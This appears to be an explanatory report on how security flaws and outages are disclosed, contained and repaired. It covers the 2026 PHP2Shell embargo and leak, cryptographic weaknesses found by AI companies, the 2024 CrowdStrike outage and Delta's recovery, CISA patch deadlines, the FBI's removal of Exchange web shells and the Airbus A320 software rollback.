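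### PHP2Shell: an embargo that almost held

PHP2Shell is the name for two critical flaws in PHP, one of which grew out of the memory fault from 2024. An attacker could use them to run code on a web server without a password. The timeline combines the PHP Foundation's account, Daubois's *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026), and several news reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
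|---|---|---|
| 11 August | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report the same fault | 0 |
| 27 August | The PHP team opens a formal advisory | 16 |
| 25 September | Developers propose a fix | 45 |
| 17 October | First recorded attempts to exploit the flaws | 67 |
| 18 October | Developers finish the fix | 68 |
| 20 October | The CVE numbers leak | 70 |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix | 71 |
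| 22 October | Planned release date | 72 |
| 27 October | News of the first apparently successful attack | 77 |
| 19 November | PHP patches seven more critical flaws | 100 |

Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted cybersecurity models. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies involved kept the flaws secret because such models can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack very quickly.

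The secret leaked in several ways almost at once. On 20 October an anonymous post appeared on the forum Hacker News, and screenshots of it spread after it was taken down. The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real and posted both CVE numbers. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), Calif published a video of its own exploit by mistake. The next morning the software supplier Chainguard released ready-built versions of PHP that already contained the fix. Suppliers and hosting companies need an early copy of the fix to protect their customers on the first day, but every additional recipient can leak the secret.

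PHP had publicly announced the coming release on 20 October without describing the flaws. Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that PHP reserved the right to publish sooner if details leaked or attacks began. The fix came out one day earlier than originally planned.

Public authorities also responded quickly. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' response team, issued *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) on the evening of 20 October, before a fix existed. It advised organisations to prepare to patch, and to consider disconnecting exposed applications from the internet if they could not patch immediately. On the day of the fix, the NSA urged owners to take unpatched systems offline, as Rijo (2026) reported in *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code*. Many owners had already taken their websites offline as a precaution,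 before the fix was available.

The leak also spread bad advice. The most commonly recommended settings change protected against only one of the two flaws. The official advisory listed a different stopgap first, but Daubois found it in none of the write-ups he read. An administrator who followed the popular advice might have felt safe for a day while still exposed to the other flaw.

Whether the leak helped attackers is less clear. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers circulated. Someone may have found the flaws independently, or word may have spread earlier than anyone noticed. Some of the early apparent attacks may have been researchers' tests, as the first traces of Log4Shell seem to have been. Mass attempts began shortly after the fix came out.

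Successful attacks took longer to appear. Six days after the fix, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported what appeared to be the first, on decoy servers that researchers had set up to attract intruders. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. A quiet week doesn't prove that the precautions were unnecessary, because they may have prevented some damage.

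The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty had been in force for less than six weeks when the news broke, and it would have given European agencies little or no head start. In August there was no known exploitation to report. If the attempts of 17 October had succeeded and PHP's developers had known, a warning might have been due a few days before the leak. Reliable evidence of success came only after the flaws were public. Under a rule like China's, the authorities would have known about the flaws by 13 August, 69 days before the fix. They could have used that time to protect public networks or to break into other people's networks.

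### When there is nobody to send the report to

Six weeks later, two companies took a different approach to disclosing flaws in technology that has no single maker. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) revealed in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company, working independently, had discovered weaknesses in encryption methods that the internet relies on. Both made the discovery while testing models they had not released. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics on which those methods are built. They do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

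The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), they will not publish their methods. The usual process would not have worked well because no company can patch a mathematical weakness. Everyone who uses the affected algorithms has to replace software, and sometimes hardware, and agree on new algorithms with everyone they communicate with. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to switch, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

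A government can do more than either company to speed up a change on that scale. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to the new standards. A day later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

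The NSA's warning was hard to interpret because the agency gave no details. Two days before the announcement, Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical attack against the newer kind of cryptography. Outsiders could not tell whether the NSA meant that research, and the British agency's technology chief had to tell journalists that the two were separate. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Customers still do not know which algorithms to replace first, but the advice to adopt the new standards is useful even so.

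State exploitation is also a greater fear here than with an ordinary software flaw. The NSA protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. If the weaknesses ever become practical to exploit, an agency could use them to read encrypted messages it recorded years ago, and switching encryption later would not protect those messages. There is no public evidence that any agency has done this. But the companies have announced no date for releasing the details, so outsiders cannot hold the government to a deadline as they would a software maker.

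Publishing everything at once would be worse, because nobody could install a repair the same day. Naming the affected algorithms on a fixed date, after critical systems have switched away from them, would preserve most of the benefit of secrecy and limit how long one government holds the advantage.

### Are embargoes now too long?

An embargo is a bet that nobody hostile will find the same flaw before the fix is ready. If others find it at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that someone does so during an embargo of *t* years is:

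P = 1 − e^(−rt)

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for unpublished flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. The table applies that rate to three embargo lengths, then shows what would happen if AI multiplied the rate by a hypothetical ten or fifty.

| Rate of rediscovery | 7 days | 45 days | 90 days |
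|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 estimate | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Ten times faster | 1.1% | 7% | 13% |
| Fifty times faster | 5% | 30% | 52% |

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days carried little risk at the old rate of discovery, but at fifty times that rate, someone else would find the flaw in that time more often than not.

PHP2Shell suggests that separate teams now find the same flaw more often, at least in important software. The mechanism behind it dates from PHP 5.3 (2009). It went unnoticed until 2024, and even then nobody found a way to exploit it. In August 2026, Calif and OpenAI reported it on the same day, and Wiz reported further ways to attack it 13 days later. OpenAI credits AI with finding the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Two separate discoverers also found the cryptographic weaknesses within months. But these cases are not a random sample, because several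 teams were examining PHP at the same time, partly through the same programme, and both AI companies were deliberately testing their models on cryptography. Two teams are surely less likely to find the same flaw in an obscure program that nobody is studying.

Shorter embargoes would also cause problems, because AI has not sped up every part of the repair. The PHP fix touched 390 files. The developers proposed it on day 45, when the CERT Coordination Center's standard deadline would have expired, and needed over three more weeks to finish it, eventually working through weekends and around the clock. The fix was still incomplete, and the November patches included a correction to it, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

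Another PHP flaw became public before it was patched, on 23 October, two days after the PHP2Shell fix. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the patch was still pending on 19 November. For those 27 days, attackers could study the flaw while users had no official fix to install.

The 2026 evidence therefore undermines the assumption that 90 days of secrecy is safe, but it doesn't support cutting every embargo to a week. A flaw that needs a ten-line correction should have a much shorter deadline than one that spans 390 files. For flaws that are harder to fix, the best way to shorten the embargo is to pay for more people who can write and test the repair. PHP's first warning came in 2024, and its small team failed to agree on a fix for two years, during which no public or private disclosure deadline was running.

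## Why did a 78-minute rollback leave days of disruption after the CrowdStrike update?

Thousands of separate owners had to install the fixes for Log4Shell and PHP2Shell, but CrowdStrike could change its software on customers' computers within minutes, without asking anyone. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update this way, and withdrew it the same way 78 minutes later. Airlines, hospitals and banks still needed days to get their computers working.

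### Why the software runs so deep in Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, protects company computers from intruders. Each computer runs a program called the sensor, which watches what other programs do and blocks behaviour that looks like an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows that every other program depends on. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that running there lets the sensor see activity across the whole system, stop malicious programs, and load early enough in start-up to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do.

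Mistakes in the kernel are much more serious than mistakes elsewhere. Windows closes an ordinary program that tries to read memory it shouldn't, but if kernel code does the same, Windows halts the whole computer and shows a blue error screen.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. New versions of the program go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The sensor separately downloads small data files containing patterns for recognising new attack techniques. Before the outage, these files skipped the staged release, and customers had no such control over them. CrowdStrike classed the files as configuration data rather than code, but a bad one could still crash the kernel.

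### The missing 21st value

The fault dates from 28 February 2024, when CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect the misuse of named pipes, which programs on a Windows computer use to exchange data. The sensor collects values that describe what a program is doing and compares them with the patterns in the latest data file. CrowdStrike's definition of this type of detection listed 21 values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

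The mismatch did no harm for 142 days. In CrowdStrike's automated tests, and in the first four sets of patterns it sent to customers, the 21st position held a wildcard, which accepts any value. The sensor therefore never had to look up the missing value.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more sets, one of which required a specific 21st value. An automated checker approved that set because the checker was written as if the sensor would supply all 21 values. The next time Windows notified the sensor of this kind of activity, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. The code had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list, so it read an invalid address and Windows crashed.

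Loading the finished file on a single test computer would probably have revealed the problem, since the crash followed so quickly. CrowdStrike relied instead on the checker, a stress test from March, and the success of earlier files.

### Seventy-eight minutes and ten days

| Date in 2024 (times in UTC) | Event | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the faulty file | 0 |
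| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike reverts it | 78 minutes |
| 24 July | Over 97% of Windows sensors are back online | 5 days |
| 25 July | CrowdStrike adds the missing check to the sensor's code | 6 days |
| 29 July | About 99% of Windows sensors are back online | 10 days |
| 9 August | CrowdStrike's target date for getting the corrected code to all customers | 21 days |

The 78 minutes include the time CrowdStrike took to notice the crashes, decide what to do and contain the problem. Its reports don't break down the total, so it is unclear whether its engineers spent most of the time discovering the crashes or working out how to respond.

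The rollback protected every computer that connected after 05:27. In New York the faulty file had arrived just after midnight, so an office computer that was off overnight was safe to turn on in the morning. Servers that run all night were exposed, as were offices in Sydney, where it was Friday afternoon. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. If the crashes had come at a steady rate, halving the response time would have spared more than four million machines. The crashes probably came faster at the start, when computers already online fetched the file, so the actual number spared would have been smaller.

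The rollback removed the update that triggered the crashes but left the underlying fault in the sensor. Until it could replace the faulty code, CrowdStrike guarded against another crash by allowing only wildcards in the 21st position. Containment took 78 minutes, and the planned repair took three weeks.

CrowdStrike's recovery percentages compare the number of Windows sensors online with the number a week earlier. They include computers that never crashed, so they overstate the recovery of those that did. If half of the computers had crashed, a figure of 97% would mean that 94% of those were back online. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the figure for 29 July is close to a full recovery. But a business can still be disrupted after its sensors are back online.

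### Why the rollback could not reach crashed machines

CrowdStrike's rollback replaced the file that sensors would download, but millions of computers had already saved the bad copy to disk. When these computers restarted, the sensor loaded that copy early in start-up and crashed Windows again, often before they could go online and download the good version. Some machines downloaded it after several restarts.

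The other computers needed a manual repair. As GeekWire described it, someone had to start each computer in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the faulty file. This is easy on one unencrypted laptop, but many companies encrypt their disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature, and a technician may then have to type in a 48-digit recovery key that is different for every machine. The affected computers included airport screens, hospital workstations and laptops in employees' homes.

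Suppose a company has 10,000 crashed computers and each takes 15 minutes to repair. That is 2,500 hours of work, which would take 50 technicians five days at ten hours a day. If CrowdStrike had reverted the file in 20 minutes instead of 78, fewer of the computers might have crashed, but each one that did would still have taken 15 minutes to repair.

Engineers found ways to automate some of the repairs. Microsoft published repair scripts and worked with Amazon and Google, which run many companies' servers. CrowdStrike helped Microsoft develop a faster fix for machines in Microsoft's cloud, and later offered customers a way to quarantine the bad file automatically during start-up. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) credits customers and partners with bringing many systems back within hours. It doesn't give the number of machines people had to repair by hand, so the share of the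 delay due to manual work is unknown.

An AI model that runs only on its developer's servers avoids this problem because customers don't have a faulty copy. Aircraft are more like the crashed computers. When Airbus had airlines return to an earlier version of its flight software in 2025, the airlines had to load it one plane at a time.

Five days after the outage, Parametrix, an insurance company that specialises in cloud outages, estimated that the outage had cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Health care and banking bore 57% of that estimated total. Parametrix expected insurance to cover at most 10% to 20% of the losses. The estimate came from a model rather than companies' accounts, and it leaves out smaller firms and the rest of the world.

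### Delta's five days

Delta Air Lines had the worst recovery of the large US airlines. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, while United cancelled about 1,500. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says United and American were nearly back to normal within three days.

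Much of Delta's trouble came after its computers had restarted. Its crew-scheduling system could not keep up with the number of changes. Cancelled flights leave crews in the wrong cities, and an airline that can't quickly match crews with planes must cancel more flights, which strands more crews. Fortune (2024) compared this to the collapse at Southwest Airlines in December 2022, when a winter storm and a struggling crew-scheduling system led to nearly 17,000 cancellations. Southwest's crisis had nothing to do with CrowdStrike, so an airline can fail this way whatever causes the first cancellations.

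Delta blames CrowdStrike for the outage, which it says cost it $500 million. It says CrowdStrike installed the update without adequate testing, a staged release, or Delta's knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike replies that its contract allowed it to update Delta's systems. CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at under $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta recovered slowly because its technology was outdated and it refused their help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

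CrowdStrike's own analysis lists the missing test and the lack of a staged release among its findings, which leaves little doubt about why the computers crashed. But the same file hit United, which recovered sooner, and this suggests that something particular to Delta caused many of the extra 5,500 cancellations. The airlines may have relied on Windows and Falcon for different parts of their operations, though, so Delta wasn't necessarily badly prepared.

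Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a Georgia judge ruled in May 2025 that Delta could try to prove CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Press accounts disagree about the rest of the ruling. Transportation Today says the judge threw out the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices, while ch-aviation says all claims could proceed except two that Delta had withdrawn. CrowdStrike told investors that the judge had partly granted its request for dismissal. In June 2026 the two companies were still exchanging evidence, and CrowdStrike has also sued Delta.

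CrowdStrike has done better against other opponents. A shareholder lawsuit ended in its favour in January 2026. In May the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a suit by stranded passengers. The passengers then asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). Passengers also have a separate case against Delta, in which a judge let them revive some of their claims (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*).

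CrowdStrike's customers have paid for most of the damage from the outage so far. The outage cost CrowdStrike about $178 million over two financial years, net of insurance, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, and another $18 million from February to April 2026. The $196 million total is less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate of the losses at large American companies. It excludes the concessions that CrowdStrike offered to keep its customers, and any award to Delta would add to it.

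### What governments could do

Public authorities mostly helped people cope with the outage. CISA published an alert on 19 July, pointed readers to CrowdStrike's repair instructions and warned that criminals were exploiting the confusion with phishing messages. The US Federal Aviation Administration held planes on the ground when airlines asked it to. In Britain the outage took down the computer system used by more than half of family doctors' practices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The National Health Service told practices to use paper records and handwritten prescriptions.

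None of these authorities could have contained the fault sooner, because only CrowdStrike could withdraw the file, and it had done so before most officials in Washington were awake. An order to repair the computers would not have achieved much either, because their owners were already desperate to do it. Extra technicians might have helped hospitals, but government agencies had their own crashed computers to repair.

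The US Transportation Department focused on Delta's passengers. It classed the cancellations as "controllable", which made the airline responsible for looking after stranded passengers. ABC News' *Transportation Department opens investigation of Delta as travel disruptions enter 5th day* reported that the department began investigating on the fifth day of the disruption. Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reported in June 2026 that the department had closed the case without seeking penalties. By then a new administration was in office. The department said that passengers had received prompt refunds, and also cited a presidential instruction that enforcement should serve the public interest. Southwest, by contrast, had paid a $35 million fine as part of a $140 million settlement after its own meltdown.

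Congress called for CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, to testify, but a senior vice president, Adam Meyers, took his place at a House subcommittee hearing on 24 September 2024. Meyers apologised and described the changes the company was making. Two months before the hearing, CrowdStrike had publicly promised to release its data files in stages. The hearing therefore came too late to prompt that promise, though it could put pressure on the company to keep it.

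Governments would have had more influence before the outage. A rule requiring security companies to release updates in stages could have prevented most of the crashes. Regulators could also have required airlines and hospitals to practise recovering from the loss of all their Windows computers at once.

### Slowing the channel down

CrowdStrike built its fast channel because attackers change their methods constantly, and a sensor updated today for a new technique protects customers better than one updated next week. The same channel delivered the faulty file to millions of computers before anyone could react, and then let CrowdStrike stop the spread in 78 minutes. If CrowdStrike had needed each customer's approval, fewer computers would have crashed, but customers would have waited longer for protection against attacks.

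A staged release keeps most of that speed. The company sends an update to a small group first, watches for trouble, and then sends it to larger and larger groups. If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of its customers' computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 machines might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. With further stages at 10% and 50%, each followed by an hour's wait, a harmless file would have reached the last customers three hours after the first.

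A three-hour delay could matter during a live attack, so a security company may want an emergency route that skips some stages. The July file didn't need that route, because CrowdStrike had sent it to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and a short delay would have done customers very little harm.

Releasing an update in stages works best when faults appear quickly. A crash within minutes is easy to spot in the first group to receive the update, but a fault that appears after a month, or only on one unusual kind of computer, can go unnoticed through every stage. The people in the first group also take on more risk for everyone else's benefit.

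By 6 August 2024 CrowdStrike had added stages to its release system for data files, with a waiting period at each stage and a rollback if problems appeared. It also let customers choose when and where to install the files. Delaying installation protects customers from a bad file, but those who delay every update will be slower to recognise new attacks.

### Changes to Windows

Microsoft also had reason to act, because the blue screens carried its name even though the fault was CrowdStrike's. In September 2024 it brought security companies together near Seattle and urged them to release updates gradually, as SecurityWeek reported. In 2025 it required members of its programme for antivirus makers to do so, a rule much like one a regulator might have written.

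Two further changes address the parts of the failure that staging cannot fix. The first, quick machine recovery, lets a Windows computer that can't start download a fix from Microsoft through a small built-in repair system. In 2024 that could have spared technicians many of their visits, though it needs a working internet connection and someone still has to prepare the fix. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates* reported that Microsoft planned to make the feature generally available in summer 2025 and let companies' administrators control it.

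Moving security software out of the kernel took longer. Outside the kernel, a fault like the one in July 2024 would normally crash the security program but leave Windows running. Selected security companies were due to receive an early version of the new system in July 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. Microsoft's *What's next* announced the system's general availability on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, 28 months after the outage.

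The new system reduces but does not end security software's reliance on the kernel. Security companies still have to rebuild their products to use it, and their customers have to install the new versions. CrowdStrike warned in 2024 that Windows needed significant work before a strong security product could work without a kernel component. A security program outside the kernel may also be easier for an attacker to switch off, so Microsoft and its partners have to protect it in other ways.

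## Do government deadlines and orders speed up repair?

An unpatched computer keeps working, unlike the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed, and its owner may never notice an intruder. Staff have to fit the repair around their other work, so deadlines should matter more for security flaws than for crashes. The United States has set such deadlines for its own agencies since 2021.

### A list of flaws that attackers already use

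On 3 November 2021 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01 (*BOD 22-01*), which created its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Under *BOD 22-01*, CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a patch from the maker. Federal civilian agencies must then fix the flaw by a set date. The default was two weeks, or six months for flaws given a CVE number before 2021, though from 2022 CISA mostly allowed three weeks.

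CISA grants no waivers, so an agency that can't patch in time has to take the system off its network or isolate it. But agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. They had to report their progress, and CISA sent a yearly summary to senior officials, including the head of the White House budget office.

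The catalogue mainly helps teams decide faster which flaws to fix first. When CISA wrote its guidance, the national database held more than 160,000 flaws, and attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of them, or at most about 6,400. A team that can't fix everything can start with the flaws in the catalogue.

CISA adds a flaw to the list only after attackers have used it, so a listing always comes too late for the first victims. By CISA's count, 42% of exploited flaws were attacked on the day they were disclosed, and half within two days. A listing is still a useful warning for everyone else, and CISA adds a flaw within 24 hours of receiving evidence that attackers have used it. Most of that evidence comes from security companies, researchers and other partners.

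### Did the deadlines work?

The most detailed early measurement comes from Bitsight, a company that scans the public internet and rates organisations' security. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) examined about 1.4 million organisations during 2023. Bitsight's scans could detect 7,772 flaws, including 195 in the catalogue, about a fifth of its entries. The scans cover only systems that outsiders can reach, but attackers usually start with these systems.

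Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix any other. Both figures account for flaws still open when the study ended.

Much of that 447-day gap would probably exist without the catalogue. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws were rated critical, compared with 30% of unlisted ones, and organisations tend to fix critical flaws sooner anyway. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted critical ones, but listing made almost no difference for medium flaws, which is hard to explain if listing alone sped up repairs.

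News of attacks also gets people to act. Organisations fixed listed flaws known from ransomware attacks about 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws. A company that has just read about a ransomware attack on a competitor has reason to patch without being told by CISA. Listed flaws also have a remedy by definition, while some unlisted flaws may have had none.

Comparing federal agencies with other organisations is a better test of the deadlines. Both groups could see the same list and dates, but only the agencies had to comply. Edwards found that agencies fixed, on average, 63% more listed flaws on time than other organisations did, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%, so agencies still missed the deadline for nearly half of these flaws.

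The order may not explain the whole difference. Larger organisations fixed listed flaws sooner, and federal agencies tend to be large. Agencies also share a dashboard that marks listed flaws on their systems. Edwards did not compare agencies' speed before and after the order, or check whether they also fixed unlisted flaws faster. If they did, they may simply have better security teams.

On the other hand, governments as a whole were among the slowest sectors in the study. That category includes state and local governments, which the directive doesn't bind, so public bodies don't seem to patch quickly by nature. Some private organisations also follow CISA's dates voluntarily, which makes the order's effect look smaller than it is. The order probably did speed up repair, but the 15 points are only a rough estimate of how much.

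### Why 43 days is not an improvement on 174

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of computer break-ins, gives a median repair time of 43 days, a figure often quoted in 2026. The report and Bitsight's study measured different things, so the drop from Bitsight's 174 days does not show that repairs became four times faster in two years.

Bitsight scanned organisations from outside, whether or not they looked for flaws themselves. Verizon drew on records from more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Qualys contributed over a billion of these records. Its customers pay for software that finds flaws, so they probably repair them sooner than most organisations do.

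The studies also use different end points for measuring repair time. Verizon's 43 days is the time to "full resolution", which probably means that an organisation has fixed every copy of the flaw it found. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it was only nine days in Qualys's data. Both figures could describe the same company if, for example, it had 100 computers with the flaw and fixed half of them in nine days and the last one on day 43.

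The biggest problem is how to count unfinished repairs. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in Verizon's data, so its 43-day median probably covers only completed repairs. In that case, about 13 of every 100 listed flaws were fully fixed within 43 days. Bitsight's median includes unfixed flaws, which makes it longer.

By Verizon's figures, repair became slower in 2025. The year before, the median was 32 days and organisations fully fixed 38% of listed flaws. One reason for the slowdown is that the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to deal with, up from 11.

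Abbasi, who works for Qualys, argues that defenders were working as hard as ever but couldn't keep up. The number of vulnerable copies in the company's data rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, though some of that growth may reflect a larger customer base. About 35% of the copies were still unfixed 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. Qualys sells automated patching, but its figures point to a limit on what deadlines can do. A deadline moves a flaw to the front of the queue, which helps less when many other flaws are already there.

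### Three days for the worst flaws

CISA responded by demanding more speed on fewer flaws. Its Directive 26-04 of June 2026 replaces 22-01. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites the risk that AI will further shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. It makes the deadline depend on four criteria:

- Asset exposure: whether outsiders can reach the affected system from the internet.
- Catalogue status: whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited flaws.
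- Exploit automation: whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack.
- Technical impact: whether the attacker gains total or only partial control of the system.

CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every flaw with a CVE number, so agencies only have to work out which of their systems are exposed. If a flaw meets all four criteria, an agency has three days to fix it and must also carry out "forensic triage", a check for intruders who got in before the patch. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for finding flaws, describes these tiers:

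| Deadline | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for intruders | A listed flaw that gives total control |
| 3 days | An unlisted flaw that gives total control of an exposed system through an automated attack |
| 14 days | Most other listed flaws |
| 60 days | An unlisted flaw on an unexposed system that allows an automated attack but gives only partial control |
| Next system upgrade | A flaw that meets none of the criteria |

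Accounts differ slightly on which systems the top tier covers. Tenable says it includes listed flaws that give an attacker total control, even on systems that outsiders can't reach. 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, says it is mainly for exposed systems and adds that weekends count towards the three-day deadline.

When CISA tried the system at one large agency, only 1% of the flaws had to be fixed within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Tenable. Sorting flaws this way should help with the growing queue, provided the agency knows which of its systems are exposed.

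CISA was already setting some three-day deadlines when the directive came out. Around that time, the security company runZero counted 31 listed flaws with three-day deadlines. PHP2Shell also got a short deadline. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had two days left.

That Thursday was still eight days after PHP released its fix. Under the old system CISA needed evidence of exploitation before it could set a deadline, and evidence of successful attacks had only just appeared. The new directive partly fixes this by covering some dangerous flaws before anyone has exploited them. PHP2Shell, which let attackers take over public web servers, would probably have qualified. Agencies don't have to follow the new timelines until 7 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether they can meet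 them.

The directive also affects some private companies. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, had planned to make similar rules compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) moved the start to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027. Cloud companies that don't follow the rules by then will lose their certification and could lose their federal customers, which is a much stronger incentive than agencies had under the old directive. Companies can sometimes meet the rules through containment alone, by making a flaw unreachable from the internet or impossible to exploit automatically.

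### Cleaning other people's servers

CISA's deadlines don't apply to most private owners, and some owners don't respond to warnings at all. In April 2021 the FBI itself entered the servers of a group of owners who hadn't responded.

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released patches for four flaws in Exchange, the email software that many organisations run on their own servers. Attackers, including a group that Microsoft linked to China, were already exploiting them. The next day, CISA ordered federal agencies to patch or disconnect their servers. Microsoft also released a one-click tool to help smaller organisations, and by 22 March it estimated that owners had patched or otherwise protected 92% of the world's Exchange servers.

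Attackers had installed web shells on many servers. These small programs let them return and run commands through a web address. A patch couldn't remove the web shells, and some owners hadn't noticed them or didn't know how to remove them.

On 9 April a federal court in Texas authorized the FBI to remove web shells that one hacking group had left on hundreds of American servers. Agents connected to each web shell, copied it as evidence, and sent the server a command to delete it. They did this without the owners' consent, though the FBI tried to notify them. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April, 42 days after Microsoft's patch.

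The operation contained one threat to those servers but did not repair them. The FBI didn't install Microsoft's patches or look for other malware, so attackers could break into a server again if its owner had done nothing. The FBI also depended on companies for the earlier stages, because security researchers had found the flaws and Microsoft had written the patches.

Six weeks is slow for containment, but most owners used that time to protect their own servers. That is a good reason for the government to wait before it acts on private servers, especially when a mistaken command could damage a working email system. Changing files on private computers without asking the owners is also uncomfortable, even when a judge approves and the government is doing it to help them.

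Microsoft couldn't simply have done the same job sooner, because American law generally forbids entering someone else's computer without permission and a company can't get a search warrant. In September 2021 Microsoft gave Exchange a fast update channel somewhat like CrowdStrike's. Updated servers now check with Microsoft every hour for temporary protections against new attacks and apply them automatically. These would block many attacks much sooner than a court could act, but only on servers whose owners had installed the newer version.

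### Six thousand aircraft in a weekend

Aviation regulators have more power than CISA because they can ground an aircraft until it is fixed. They used this power in November 2025 for the Airbus A320 family, which includes some of the world's most common airliners.

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched downwards, injuring at least 15 people. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the aircraft's flight-control computers running a recent version of the software. On Friday 28 November Airbus told airlines to take immediate action. The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to fix each affected aircraft before it carried passengers again.

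About 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half of the A320 family then in service. Most needed a software rollback, which took mechanics two or three hours per aircraft. Some older aircraft needed new hardware and had to wait longer. By Monday 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the repair. Airlines had therefore fixed more than 98% in three days, over the busy US Thanksgiving weekend.

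For comparison, the average organisation in Wiz's Log4Shell sample took ten days to patch 45% of its vulnerable cloud systems. Airlines had advantages besides the order. They knew which aircraft they had and which software each one ran, they employed trained mechanics, and the earlier software version had already flown safely thousands of times.

Airlines might have made the repair at Airbus's request, without a regulator's order, since none of them wants an aircraft to dive unexpectedly. Airbus and EASA acted on the same day, so their effects can't be separated. But EASA's directive made the repair compulsory for every airline under its authority, and other countries' regulators issued matching orders. Airlines could not legally delay the work until after the holiday, so those that did it promptly didn't have to worry about losing passengers to those that would have waited.

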